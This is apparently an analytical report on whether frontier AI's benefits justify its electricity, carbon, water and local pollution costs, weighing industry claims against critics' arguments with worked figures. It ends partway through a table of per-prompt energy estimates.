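# Do the Benefits of Frontier AI Justify Its Environmental Costs? The Case Made by Industry and Its Critics

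## The question and the terms it depends on

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence systems of their time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Building and running them takes very large amounts of computing, and therefore electricity, water, chips and land. The AI industry holds that gains in productivity, medicine and science outweigh the environmental damage. Critics reply that many of these gains are speculative, or go to people who do not bear the harm. The two sides often argue about different things, partly because "is it worth it?" can refer to four different decisions, and partly because "cost", "benefit" and even "AI" each have more than one meaning.

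### How a frontier model works and why it needs data centres

Training is the stage that builds the model. A developer runs a huge body of text and other data through a network of up to trillions of adjustable numbers, and software keeps changing those numbers so that the network predicts the data better. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, Ostrovsky (2026) puts a recent frontier training run at around 10^26 calculations, a 1 with 26 zeros after it. If everyone on Earth did one calculation a second, this would take about 400 million years. A 2025 California law, as summarised by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train.

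Inference is each later use of the finished model to produce an answer. One reply takes some 100 trillion calculations, about a trillionth of the training run, but users request billions of replies a day. For that reason, *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, treats inference as the larger part of the operating footprint. LSE's *What direct risks does AI pose to the climate and environment* puts it at 80–90% of AI computing. The split between training and inference is uncertain because most commercial providers do not publish energy data and because, according to Ostrovsky, companies use many times as much computing on experiments and abandoned models as on the final training run.

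Both stages need data centres, buildings full of computers that store data or run software. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that a 2024 iPad Pro would need several hundred thousand years to train xAI's Grok 4 model. Developers instead connect as many as hundreds of thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, and pack them tightly so they can exchange data quickly. A cabinet of 72 GPUs, a little over two metres tall, draws more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes. A cabinet in an ordinary data centre draws about 10 kilowatts.

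Almost all of that power ends up as heat, which the operator has to remove. Liquid carries the heat from the chips to water, which is then cooled in one of two ways. An evaporative tower cools the water by letting some of it evaporate, so that portion is lost. An air-cooled chiller blows outside air over coils of refrigerant and keeps most of the water in circulation, but it generally uses more electricity.

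### From electricity to carbon, smoke and water

Most of the damage comes from generating the electricity. In 2024 natural gas supplied 40% of the electricity for US data centres, wind and solar about 24%, nuclear 20% and coal 15%, according to *The Paradox of AI and Climate* (Cho, 2026). Burning gas or coal releases carbon dioxide, which mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne emitted in Virginia warms the planet as much as a tonne emitted in Poland. Burning these fuels also produces nitrogen oxides, which do most of their harm within the region. One of them, nitrogen dioxide, aggravates respiratory disease. Some operators, short of grid connections, have installed gas turbines at their data centres, which exposes people living nearby to the exhaust.

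Water leaves the system in on-site cooling towers and at power stations with steam turbines. *Position* (2026), a paper on the footprint of open-source AI, distinguishes withdrawal (water that a facility takes from a source) from consumption (water that it does not return locally). Consumption makes a dry place drier, and how much it matters depends on the river basin. Cho cites 300,000 gallons a day for a standard US data centre, about as much as 1,000 households use, and up to 5 million for a large one.

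The same unit of electricity can therefore contribute to climate change, air pollution and water use, and *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) criticizes earlier research for studying these effects separately. Hardware also harms the environment before it is switched on, through mining, chip manufacture and construction, and again when operators discard it.

### Units

A watt measures the rate at which a device uses energy. A watt-hour measures an amount of energy, so a 10-watt bulb uses 10 watt-hours in an hour. A data centre's size in megawatts is usually the maximum rate at which it can use energy. Sites range from under 50 megawatts, enough to power a small city such as Albany in New York, to over 1,000, enough to power San Diego. Epoch AI estimates that they typically average 60–80% of capacity. A 1,000-megawatt site running at 70% would use about 6 terawatt-hours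 in a year.

| Unit | Size | Everyday scale |
|---|---|---|
| Watt-hour (Wh) | the base unit | A free chatbot's reply to a 100-word message takes about 0.6 Wh, less than a microwave uses in ten seconds |
| Kilowatt-hour (kWh) | 1,000 Wh | An average American household uses about 29 kWh a day |
| Megawatt-hour (MWh) | 1 million Wh | About five weeks of that household's electricity |
| Terawatt-hour (TWh) | 1 trillion Wh | A year's electricity for some 94,000 such households |

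The household and chatbot figures come from Ostrovsky, and the larger comparisons are calculated by multiplying them. The world used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), a release from the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body.

### Four questions inside one

Whether AI as a whole is worth its costs is the broadest question, but it has the fewest practical consequences because nobody can choose between all of AI and none of it, and some of the costs have already been incurred.

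Investors and governments face a choice about the next increase in computing, which is large. The record power capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, and the IEA expects the electricity use of all data centres to rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030. Someone can think the computing added so far has been worth building and still doubt that the next doubling will be.

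A county board or utility regulator decides the narrower question of whether a particular data centre is worth building in a particular place. The answer depends largely on local facts. Google's data centre in Finland ran on 97% low-carbon energy in 2022, while its centres in Asia ran on 4–18%, according to the Center for Sustainable Systems' *Artificial Intelligence and Data Centers* (2026), a University of Michigan factsheet.

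The user or their employer also decides whether a given use is worth its energy. The 0.6 Wh figure does not represent every use well. In *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026), a measurement study, the same model used 23 times as much energy per response on problem-solving as on a lighter task, about 0.6 Wh compared with 0.03 Wh. Across the models in *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, energy per query varied 63-fold, far more than quality did. The IEA estimates that video generation, extended reasoning and agentic tasks (long jobs the model carries out by itself) use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

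Suppose a nurse in Oregon asks Grok to put a discharge letter into plain language. If the reply uses about as much energy as a free chatbot's reply usually does, almost any saving of time justifies it. But xAI trained Grok 4 at a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, which it powered with hastily assembled gas turbines that reportedly lacked pollution controls. University of Tennessee researchers, in an analysis for *TIME*, found that nitrogen dioxide spiked in neighbourhoods near the site. A reader can consistently approve of the nurse's request and object to that power supply in that place. The objection would not rule out a site in Finland, and approving of the request is not an argument for xAI's next expansion. A data centre with clean power and local support can also be used wastefully, for example to generate video that nobody watches.

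### Which cost, and compared with what

Total cost is everything an activity uses or damages over some period. Average cost is that total divided by the number of units, and marginal cost is what one more unit adds. Suppose a model takes 300 billion Wh to train and then gives a trillion answers at 0.3 Wh each. The total is 600 billion Wh and the average is 0.6 Wh per answer, but one more answer adds only 0.3 Wh because the training energy has already been used. For a company deciding whether to train a similar successor, the marginal cost is at least 300 billion Wh. Ostrovsky's 0.6 Wh is an average, since it includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

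A small amount of electricity per prompt can also add up to a large total. Physics World's *AI data centres electricity use nears country scale levels* gives 0.42 Wh for an average text prompt and 383 billion Wh a year for ChatGPT's traffic, which implies some 900 billion prompts. That much electricity would supply the households of nearly three million people in sub-Saharan Africa, but it is less than a thousandth of what all data centres used in 2025. Estimating the whole industry's electricity use from text prompts, or the reverse, will therefore give the wrong answer.

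The gap between average and marginal matters even more for emissions. The 2024 fuel mix above is an average, so it does not show which power stations run harder or stay open longer because a new data centre has joined the grid. Joshi (2026), in *The AI Climate Hoax*, a report for climate campaign groups, argues that the extra demand keeps fossil plants open, and Cho reports that 15 US coal plants due to retire in 2025 stayed open to power data centres. But Alexis Abramson, dean of the Columbia Climate School, told Cho that more than 90% of new generation worldwide is renewable. Both can be true, since most of what the world builds may be clean while old plants in Virginia or Georgia close later than planned. For a data centre on one of those grids, the late closures matter more than the world figure.

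An external cost is harm to people who neither buy nor sell the product that causes it. A data centre's electricity bill is a private cost, because the operator pays it and recovers the money from customers. If the data centre's air pollution gives a neighbour an asthma attack, the operator doesn't pay for that harm unless a law or tax requires it. Benefits can be external too. If a model helps researchers develop a cheaper battery, people who have never paid for AI will gain from it, and defenders of the industry can fairly count that gain.

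All of these are differences between what happens and what would have happened otherwise (the counterfactual). If a town turns away a data centre, the same machines may be built in a nearby county on a dirtier grid, or not built at all. A drug that AI helped to find might have arrived three years later without it, in which case AI's contribution is getting it three years sooner. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) calls for every environmental claim to state its counterfactual, and adds that a good application in one sector should not be credited to AI infrastructure as a whole.

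Gains and losses also differ in how widely they spread. A diffuse gain reaches very many people but may give each of them little, like the minutes the nurse saves. A concentrated harm falls heavily on a small or identifiable group, often the neighbours of a site. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) presents the usual picture in this debate from a human-rights standpoint: the digital benefits are worldwide, while the harms fall on local residents who have little say. This is a fair picture of turbine exhaust and water use. It does not fit carbon, whose harm is spread across the world, or some of the gains, since profits go to a fairly small number of shareholders.

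### Which AI

A specialised model does one task, such as reading scans, and usually takes far less computing than a frontier model. The best-known example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Even among protein models, Epoch AI finds that the top general-purpose ones take about ten times as much computing to train as specialised ones like AlphaFold. The Center for Sustainable Systems estimates that generative AI, which produces new text or images, takes up to 33 times as much energy to run as task-specific software doing the same job.

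Public argument often credits frontier models with the achievements of specialised ones. Joshi quotes the journalist Karen Hao, who compares the word "AI" to the word "transportation": it covers both a bicycle and a rocket, and the bicycle's usefulness is no reason to build the rocket. When Joshi sorted the industry's claims of climate benefit, most concerned what Joshi calls traditional AI, while most of the projected growth in energy use came from generative tools. Joshi writes as a campaigner, and the line between traditional and generative AI differs somewhat from the line between specialised and frontier models, since many generative models are small. Even so, a benefit counts in favour of frontier computing only if frontier computing produced it, and only to the extent that a smaller model would not have.

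The second condition may hold in some cases and not in others. Ostrovsky expects many energy savings to come from older kinds of machine learning but sees promise in frontier models for scientific discovery, where no narrow substitute may exist. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) proposes choosing the model with the highest value of P / (E + λC), where P is performance in the field concerned, E is energy used over the model's life, C is cost, and λ is the weight given to cost. As it stands, the formula would reward poor models that use little energy and money. If cost is left out, a system that scores 50 using one unit of energy beats a system that scores 90 using two. A hospital choosing a model to read scans would first set a minimum score and then look for the lowest energy use, which is closer to the paper's own phrase, "task-relevant sufficiency".

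### Two senses of "justify"

The claim that the benefits justify the costs may mean that the total gain exceeds the total loss, or that the arrangement is fair to the people who lose. Suppose a data centre brings ten million users a gain worth $2 each, and costs 200 nearby households $20,000 each in illness and lost property value. The gains come to $20 million and the losses to $4 million, so the project easily passes the first test. It would pass even if nobody compensated the households, although the gains would cover full compensation five times over. Whether it is fair depends on things the totals leave out, namely whether the households had a say, whether anyone compensates them, and whether they were already breathing worse air than the rest of the city.

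The two senses can also differ in the other direction. A town might vote for a data centre, collect generous taxes from it and have no complaints, while the computing done there benefits people so little that the harm from its carbon emissions alone outweighs the benefit. Moral philosophers disagree about how far the first sense can substitute for the second, and about whether small gains to millions can be added together and weighed against a grave harm to one person.

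## The arguments of industry and its critics

Defenders of the AI industry mostly argue that its total benefits exceed its total harms. Critics dispute these totals, and they also raise objections about fairness that would hold even if the benefits were greater.

### Small per use

Sam Altman (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on his blog in June that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh, which an oven uses in a little over a second. Defenders argue from such figures that because each query uses almost no electricity, neither does a person's total use of AI, so someone who worries about the climate should start with something else. They make a similar argument about global use, since data centres of every kind used only 1.7% of the world's electricity in 2025. Some add that nobody objects to the electricity used for television or microwave popcorn, so there is no reason to single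 out AI. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, reply that AI already does real environmental harm, and that a government with a limited emissions budget could favour some uses of AI over others.

For one person sending text prompts, the industry's argument is sound. But multiplying the typical figure by the number of prompts underestimates a large organisation's total. Suppose nine requests out of ten use 0.3 Wh and the tenth, a long coding job, uses 4 Wh. The multiplication gives 3 Wh, but the ten requests actually use 6.7 Wh, 60% of it for the coding job. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) models Australian universities and finds about the same concentration, with the top 10% of requests using about 60% of the electricity. Software also turns one visible prompt into several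 hidden calls to the model. The simple multiplication is therefore too low by a factor of about 3.4 today, and about 15 in a scenario of heavy use in 2030.

The totals in that model are still small. A university with 20,000 students would use 17.3 MWh a year on AI, less than two average American households use, and 287 MWh in the 2030 scenario, as much as 27 households. The model leaves out training, and its estimates for 2030 range from 42 to 831 MWh. *Toward Sustainable Agentic AI* (2026) reports estimates of 2 to 42 Wh for an agent to complete one coding task, roughly 7 to 120 times Altman's figure.

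The worldwide version describes a single year, but the industry plans to grow. In September 2025 Altman proposed a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. The infrastructure produced in one year, running at 70% of capacity, would use about 320 TWh annually, two-thirds of what all data centres used in 2025. The small amount of energy a prompt uses does not justify a plan on that scale. Companies could settle most of this dispute by publishing the number of requests they handle and the mean energy per request, instead of a figure for a typical request.

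### Gallons per prompt

Some of the figures in circulation are wrong. At an event in New Delhi in February 2026, Altman rejected the claim that ChatGPT uses "17 gallons of water for each query", as quoted in TechRadar's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT water use claims are 'completely untrue'*. He was right. His own figure, 0.000085 gallons or about a third of a millilitre, is 200,000 times smaller. Independent estimates are much higher than Altman's but still far below a gallon. Luccioni and colleagues cite an estimate of half a litre for 10 to 50 queries to GPT-3, an older model. In *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models*, Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues (2024) estimated 0.14 litres for a 500-word page, including water used at power stations and a generous allowance for making the hardware.

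*The Urgent Case Against Data Centers* (2026), by the campaign group Food & Water Watch, cites an estimate that GPT-4 uses "as much as" three 16.9-ounce bottles of water, about 1.5 litres, to write a 100-word email. Per word, that is more than 50 times the figure from Ren and colleagues. This worst case misleads readers who take it as typical. The report also states that a ChatGPT text search uses nearly ten times as much electricity as an ordinary Google search, citing a newspaper article from June 2024, a year before Altman published the 0.34 Wh figure.

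High estimates of AI's electricity use often come from outside researchers, who tend to run a model on one request at a time, while a commercial service handles many at once on the same chips. According to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), such tests overstate the energy use of real services by 4 to 20 times. Critics who rely on them will therefore usually overestimate electricity use, though defenders will usually underestimate it if they multiply the energy of a typical prompt by the number of prompts.

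Altman's explanation was weaker than his denial. He said that OpenAI had moved away from evaporative cooling, but *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an industry report that 56% of data centres worldwide still use it in some form. Food & Water Watch attributes about 71% of a data centre's water footprint to generating its electricity, and Altman did not say whether his figure includes that water.

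The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, claims in *The Problem of Data Centers* that a single data centre consumes as much water as a city of 50,000 people. Its source is a 2022 web page from a sensor manufacturer. Cho's upper figure of 5 million gallons a day would supply about 17,000 households, or some 42,000 people, so the comparison is about right for the largest sites but about twenty times too high for a standard data centre.

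### What ten gigawatts might do

Altman's September 2025 post, *Abundant Intelligence*, is the best-known statement of what more computing might bring. Altman wrote that with 10 gigawatts of computing, AI might find a cure for cancer or provide a personal tutor for every student on earth. An energy engineer told Fortune (2025) that 10 gigawatts is more than the peak electricity demand of Switzerland or Portugal. Running at 70% of capacity, that much computing would use about 61 TWh a year, or 0.2% of the world's electricity. Few people would object to using that much electricity if it led to a cure for cancer.

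The difficulty is that Altman himself wrote "maybe". He had given a reason for optimism that February in another post, *Three Observations*. He argued that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each equal step up in intelligence takes, say, ten times the resources of the last. He also argued that the economic and social value of each equal step grows "super-exponentially".

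Altman's conclusion depends on the second part of his argument, that value grows super-exponentially. Each step up in intelligence multiplies the cost by ten. If each step multiplies value by three, two steps cost a hundred times as much and bring only nine times the value, so the returns get steadily worse. If each step multiplies value by ten, value keeps pace with cost. With super-exponential growth, the multiplier itself keeps rising, so it would eventually pass ten, and value would then grow faster than cost. The benefits would also outgrow pollution, which rises roughly in line with the resources used. Altman supported the claim about logarithms with scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's size and its performance, but he gave no evidence for the claim about value. Economists could test it by measuring whether the value produced per unit of computing rises or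 falls as models grow.

The argument also leaves out computing used for things other than cancer research and tutoring. A week after *Abundant Intelligence* appeared, OpenAI launched Sora 2, an app for making and sharing videos. Within days Altman reported that people were making far more videos than expected, many of them "for very small audiences". Companies sell computing to whoever pays for it, so a fair comparison would weigh the pollution against everything the computing is used for.

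In *No technology has me dreaming bigger than AI*, Pichai (2026) cited benefits that already exist. Google's chief executive told a summit in New Delhi that more than three million researchers use the protein database AlphaFold, that the Indian government had sent AI-based monsoon forecasts to millions of farmers, and that Google had helped El Salvador bring affordable AI diagnosis to thousands of people. These examples are better evidence than predictions of future benefits, but critics can point out that AlphaFold and the forecasting model are specialised.

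### The energy it takes to train a human

Altman made his most quoted defence at the same New Delhi event, held on 20 February 2026 according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026). He accepted that questions about AI's total energy use were "fair" but, according to Futurism, called it "unfair" to compare the energy of training a model with the energy a human uses to answer one query. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said, citing 20 years of life and food and, before that, the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. He said the proper comparison is between a trained model and a trained person answering the same question, and that AI has "probably" caught up on that measure.

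The argument is partly right, because a model trained once can produce billions of answers. Twenty years of food at 2,000 calories a day contains about 17 MWh of energy. *Comparative Analysis of Carbon Footprint in Manual vs. LLM-Assisted Code Development* (Cheung, Kaul and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate of 50 GWh for training GPT-4, about as much energy as 3,000 people get from food over 20 years. That is not much when spread over hundreds of millions of users. The point about evolution doesn't strengthen the argument, since the same evolution produced the engineers who built ChatGPT and the people who wrote its training text.

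The comparison fails as a defence because the person exists anyway. If the nurse in Oregon lets a chatbot write the discharge letter, the nurse has still consumed 17 MWh of food energy over 20 years and will keep eating. Using AI doesn't reduce that consumption, so it can't be counted as a saving.

Researchers have published more careful versions of the argument. In *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*, Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024) attributed a share of an average resident's yearly emissions to the writer. Ren and colleagues used a share of home electricity instead. The average American uses 4,437 kWh a year at home, a continuous draw of about half a kilowatt. Someone writing 300 words an hour takes 1.67 hours to write a 500-word page, so the page accounts for 0.85 kWh. Cheung and colleagues studied 12 programming contest problems, counted only the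 electricity for the programmer's laptop and for running the code, and reached the opposite result.

| Study | What it counts for the person | What it counts for AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomlinson and colleagues | All of a resident's emissions during the writing time | Training and queries | The person emits 130 to 1,500 times as much carbon per page |
| Ren and colleagues | Home electricity during the writing time | Running the model, including cooling | The person uses 44 times as much energy in the US and 3.4 times as much in India |
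| Cheung and colleagues | A laptop and the running of the code | Training and queries, at 11 Wh per query | AI-assisted coding emits 33 times as much carbon |

Ren and colleagues defend their method by arguing that an employer in effect rents part of a person's life, so everything the person uses in those hours counts toward the work's environmental footprint. That may be a reasonable way to divide responsibility for emissions, but it doesn't measure what AI saves, because the worker's fridge runs whether or not the worker is writing. Ren and colleagues themselves think AI is unlikely to simply replace people.

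The result from Cheung and colleagues is also sensitive to its assumptions. They use a laptop that draws about 4 watts, while the one in Tomlinson and colleagues' study draws 75. They also use an old, high estimate of 11 Wh per query, and replacing it with Ostrovsky's 0.6 Wh would remove most of the gap.

Studies of what people do with the time that AI frees could settle whether it saves energy. It does if a firm gives up an office or cancels flights, but if people take on more work, the extra work should be counted as a productivity benefit, not an energy saving.

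### Cutting emissions elsewhere

Google devoted more space to AI's environmental benefits in its 2026 sustainability report than in the previous one, with examples from autonomous vehicles to solar power, according to Axios' *The AI boom tests the limits of growth*. Such examples support the case for frontier AI only if the applications cut emissions, the cuts exceed the emissions AI adds, and the cuts depend on the frontier models that are driving the growth in computing.

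There is some evidence that AI can reduce emissions. Luccioni and colleagues cite a Google study in which AI-assisted navigation cut users' emissions by 3.4% on average, but they call the broader claims about AI and climate largely hypothetical. In the climate-economy model in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026), AI adds emissions on balance unless governments tighten climate policy.

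Companies also point to their own efficiency. Microsoft's chief sustainability officer, Melanie Nakagawa, told Axios that the aim was "to reduce the intensity of each unit of growth over time". That would lower emissions per unit, but warming depends on total emissions. Google's electricity use rose by more than 140% between 2021 and 2025, so emissions per unit of electricity would have to fall by about 58% for the total to stay level. Companies plan to close the gap by contracting for renewable power and buying carbon offsets, which pay for emission cuts elsewhere. Luccioni and colleagues object that a buyer can rarely prove that the cuts would not have happened anyway, and that an offset does nothing for people breathing the exhaust.

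### Delay and rivals

*Abundant Intelligence* also argues that if computing is scarce, the world will have to choose between the cure and the tutors, and "no one wants to make that choice, so let's go build". A stronger version of this argument is that people the cure would have saved die in each year it is delayed, and their deaths count as much as deaths from pollution.

Whether the gain is large enough depends on a probability that nobody knows to within a factor of ten. Cancer kills about ten million people a year. If another 10 gigawatts had one chance in a thousand of bringing a cure a year sooner, building it would save 10,000 lives on average. The AI Now Institute cites an estimate that air pollution from US data centres could cause 1,300 premature deaths a year by 2030. Building looks worthwhile on those numbers, but not if the chance is one in ten thousand, because the expected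 gain is then 1,000 lives, fewer than the estimated deaths.

The argument that building data centers now will bring a cure sooner holds only if a lack of computing is delaying the cure. If clinical trials are the slow part, extra chips will not speed it up. Medical researchers could find out which steps take the most time, which would test the argument better than any forecast. The choice is also rarely between building now and never building, because a county board can often require proper pollution controls and accept a delay of some months. Supporters would then have to show that those months matter.

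In the same post, Altman wrote that other countries were building chip factories and power plants much faster than the US, and that OpenAI wanted to help "turn that tide". Others go further and argue that if one company holds back, a rival will build instead, so holding back gives up the benefits without reducing environmental harm.

Suppose a company cancels a site that would have emitted a million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and rivals build 60% of that computing elsewhere. If their power is equally clean, cancelling avoids 400,000 tonnes a year. If their power is twice as dirty, they emit 1.2 million tonnes, 200,000 more than the cancelled site would have. The argument that rivals would build anyway can be correct about carbon, depending on how much they build and on which grid. It is wrong about smoke, because the cancelled site's neighbours breathe cleaner air whatever happens elsewhere.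 If every company reasons this way, all of them build because the others do, which is a reason to seek an agreement between them.

A company that argues rivals would build frontier AI anyway also weakens its own argument that delay would lead to deaths. To the extent that rivals would build it, they would also make the cure possible, and one company's delay would cause few additional deaths.

### Benefits later, harm now

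Critics first object that the industry sets hoped-for benefits against harm that people already suffer. The AI Now Institute finds "a deep lack of evidence of benefits" and argues that companies are building for projected demand, not demonstrated need. It cites a consultancy's estimate that AI companies will need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to make the construction pay, more than the combined 2024 revenue of Amazon, Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, told Axios that the industry's reply is "Just wait". He found it "not completely convincing" but added that nobody could completely rule it out.

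An uncertain benefit still has some value, so the complaint is a reason to discount the industry's promises but not to ignore them. The division between present and future is also less clear than critics suggest, because some benefits have already arrived, such as the minutes the nurse saves, while most climate damage lies ahead and the 1,300 deaths are a projection.

The AI Now Institute argues that utilities and technology firms exaggerate future demand, but in the same document it cites forecasts that data-centre emissions will triple by 2035. If the demand forecasts are exaggerated, the emissions forecasts probably are too. The critics' best reply is that utilities may build gas plants for demand that never arrives, and then keep running them.

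Anyone can list what companies promised for a given year and later check how much of it happened, which will test this complaint better than argument can.

### Which models earned the credit

Others share Joshi's objection that frontier models get credit for the work of specialised ones. Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher in Amsterdam, and Boris Gamazaychikov, who advises companies on AI's footprint, told Axios that many of the applications companies advertise use fairly narrow models. Pichai's speech partly supports them, since AlphaFold and the forecasting model behind the monsoon alerts would exist without a chatbot. *Putting Large Language Models into Environmental Context* proposes using a small specialised model for routine work and passing a task to a large general model only when necessary.

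The critics' argument is sound about the past cases, but it doesn't show that frontier models bring no comparable benefits, which could be true one year and false the next. AI companies reply that advances in frontier models lead to many later applications, including narrow ones. Showing this would require tracing particular applications back to those advances. Trials comparing frontier and specialised models on the same tasks would show how often the larger model is necessary.

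### Different people gain and lose

*Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, a United Nations University report (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026), also describes gains that spread widely and burdens that can stay local. Cleaner electricity doesn't necessarily solve this, because some low-carbon sources use a lot of water, so a company can cut its carbon emissions and still leave a dry river basin with less water.

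Food & Water Watch makes the harsher claim that the benefits go to the wealthy. It cites profits and personal fortunes, such as Mark Zuckerberg's, which more than tripled between 2023 and 2025. Evidence about the owners' wealth doesn't show who benefits from using a free chatbot, and Altman says hundreds of millions of people use one.

The mismatch between who benefits from AI and who bears its environmental costs affects fairness but not the total benefits or costs, so much depends on whether the losers are compensated. Compensation usually comes through local taxes. The AI Now Institute reports that the few states that have calculated the effect lose between 52 and 70 cents on every dollar of sales tax they waive for data centres. Records of who uses AI, who lives near the sites and where the tax money goes could be used to check, in each place, whether the mismatch exists and whether the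 losers are compensated.

### Cheaper answers, more answers

The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in the 1860s that as industry used coal more efficiently, it burned more of it. Luccioni and colleagues apply this to AI, arguing that more efficient chips make answers cheaper, so people use AI more and total energy use can rise. They note that Nvidia shipped 3.7 million GPUs in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, although the chips had become more efficient.

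The critics' main premise comes from Altman's *Three Observations*, which says that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year and that "lower prices lead to much more use". Price and energy per use are different, but they often fall together.

AI's total energy use depends on whether demand grows faster than efficiency. If the energy per answer falls to a tenth, total use halves when people ask for five times as many answers and doubles when they ask for twenty times as many. Forecasters in the early 2000s predicted that computing would use vast amounts of electricity, but efficiency gains kept consumption below their forecasts. Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge this precedent but doubt that AI must follow it, a question that measurements of total use will settle.

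Even if AI use grows faster than efficiency improves, that refutes only the industry's argument that better technology will shrink the environmental footprint by itself. The additional use also has some value to users, which should be weighed against its environmental costs.

### People who had no say

The AI Now Institute describes non-disclosure agreements that keep the public, and sometimes local officials, out of decisions about data centres. Food & Water Watch gives the example of St. Charles, Missouri, where the developers of "Project Cumulus" never revealed which company would use the site. After more than 5,500 residents objected, the city council voted for a one-year moratorium in August 2025.

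This complaint does not depend on any total, but the claim that residents have no say is true only in some places. Food & Water Watch itself cites a count of $64 billion in projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed by March 2025. A town's vote also leaves out others with a stake, including patients elsewhere who might benefit and people abroad who will be affected by the carbon emissions. Permit records could show how often companies demanded secrecy and how far ahead of the vote residents learned of the plan.

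Food & Water Watch concludes that governments at every level should halt new data centres until they have rules that fully protect people and the environment. Its case depends on the premise that "piecemeal regulations" are inadequate. Such regulations include pollution controls on gas turbines and a rule that data centres pay for their own power lines. Supporters of a halt have to show that these rules would fail or come too late. The second is easier to argue, since a power plant can run for decades, and Food & Water Watch warns that households may keep paying for transmission lines after a data centre stops buying power. A halt would also mean losing whatever the computing would have produced in the meantime. Food & Water Watch does not account for that loss, much as Altman's argument from delay omits the downsides of building.

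## Measurements of AI's electricity, carbon and water use

Meter readings would settle many of the disputes between the industry and its critics, but companies publish few. Most available figures are estimates, and every estimation method involves some guesswork.

### Where the figures come from

A company can measure the average electricity use of its own prompts by dividing the electricity its machines draw by the number of requests they serve. The result depends on whether it counts only the AI chips or also the ordinary processors, the machines kept idle in case demand rises, and the cooling. When Altman gave 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query, he did not say which of these he had included.

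Researchers without metered data often estimate electricity use from a list of data centers. They estimate each site's capacity in megawatts, assume what share of it is used on average, and multiply by the 8,760 hours in a year. A 100-megawatt site uses 0.53 TWh a year at 60% of capacity and 0.70 TWh at 80%, so assuming 80% instead of 60% raises the estimate by a third.

The IEA uses satellite images to track construction, and found that the capacity of "AI factories", data centres designed specifically for AI, more than tripled in 18 months. The images show roofs, cooling equipment and cleared land, but not how many of the machines inside are running.

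AI's electricity use can also be estimated from chip sales. Nvidia shipped 3.7 million GPUs in 2024, and a cabinet of 72 recent ones draws about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the equipment around them. If all of the 2024 chips ran at 70% of that power, they would use about 32 TWh a year before cooling. This estimate counts chips that are not yet in use and leaves out those that Google designs for itself.

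### World electricity use

The IEA estimated in April 2026 that all data centres, including those not used for AI, consumed 485 TWh of electricity in 2025. Their use grew 17% that year, while world electricity demand grew 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Use at AI-focused data centres grew 50%. The IEA expects use at these sites to triple by 2030, when all data centres together would use 950 TWh, about 3% of world demand.

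Over the same period, the IEA finds, the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. If electricity use at AI sites rises by half in a year while each task takes a tenth of the energy, those sites do roughly 15 times as much work, though some of the electricity goes into training. Major providers reported only three times as many active users, so much of the growth probably came from people making more requests, and more energy-intensive ones such as video and agentic tasks. Simple text queries are a small part of the total. The IEA calculates that if they replaced every conventional web search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of the electricity data centres use.

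A June 2026 United Nations University report by Aczel and colleagues uses a lower total of 448 TWh for 2025. They took AI's share, 93 TWh or about a fifth of the total, from a forecast that the market-research firm Gartner issued in November 2025, and the 448 TWh probably comes from the same forecast. The IEA published its estimate after the year had ended, so the 37 TWh gap more likely reflects an older forecast than a disagreement about the evidence. For 2030, Aczel and colleagues switch to an earlier IEA projection of 945 TWh, and combining the two sources makes their growth rate slightly too high.

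The figure of a fifth for AI is much less certain than either total. *The environmental impact of ICT* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026), a review by engineers at KU Leuven in Belgium, repeats the IEA's reasons: studies define AI differently, the line between AI and other computing is blurring, and operators publish little about which jobs use the power. AI also runs in ordinary data centres, so the electricity used by "AI-focused sites" is not the same as the electricity used by AI.

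The United States accounts for about half of the world's data centre electricity use, with 247 TWh in 2025 against 86 TWh in Europe, according to *Climate Divide Data Centers*, a study by the Öko-Institut, a German environmental research institute. The study also puts data centres at about 4% of world electricity use, but its own total of 485 TWh is only 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh used worldwide. National shares can be far higher. Aczel and colleagues report that data centres took 21% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2023, up from 5% in 2015.

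### Energy per prompt

| Task | Energy | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting a message as spam or not | About 0.002 Wh | A specialised task, not a chatbot's reply |
| Average ChatGPT query (Altman) | 0.34 Wh | The method, so nobody can tell what it covers |
| Text prompt (Aczel and colleagues) | 0.42 Wh | Training and hardware; an assumed average, not a meter reading |
| Chatbot reply to a 100-word message (Ostrovsky) | 0.6 Wh | Longer jobs; it does include a share of development |
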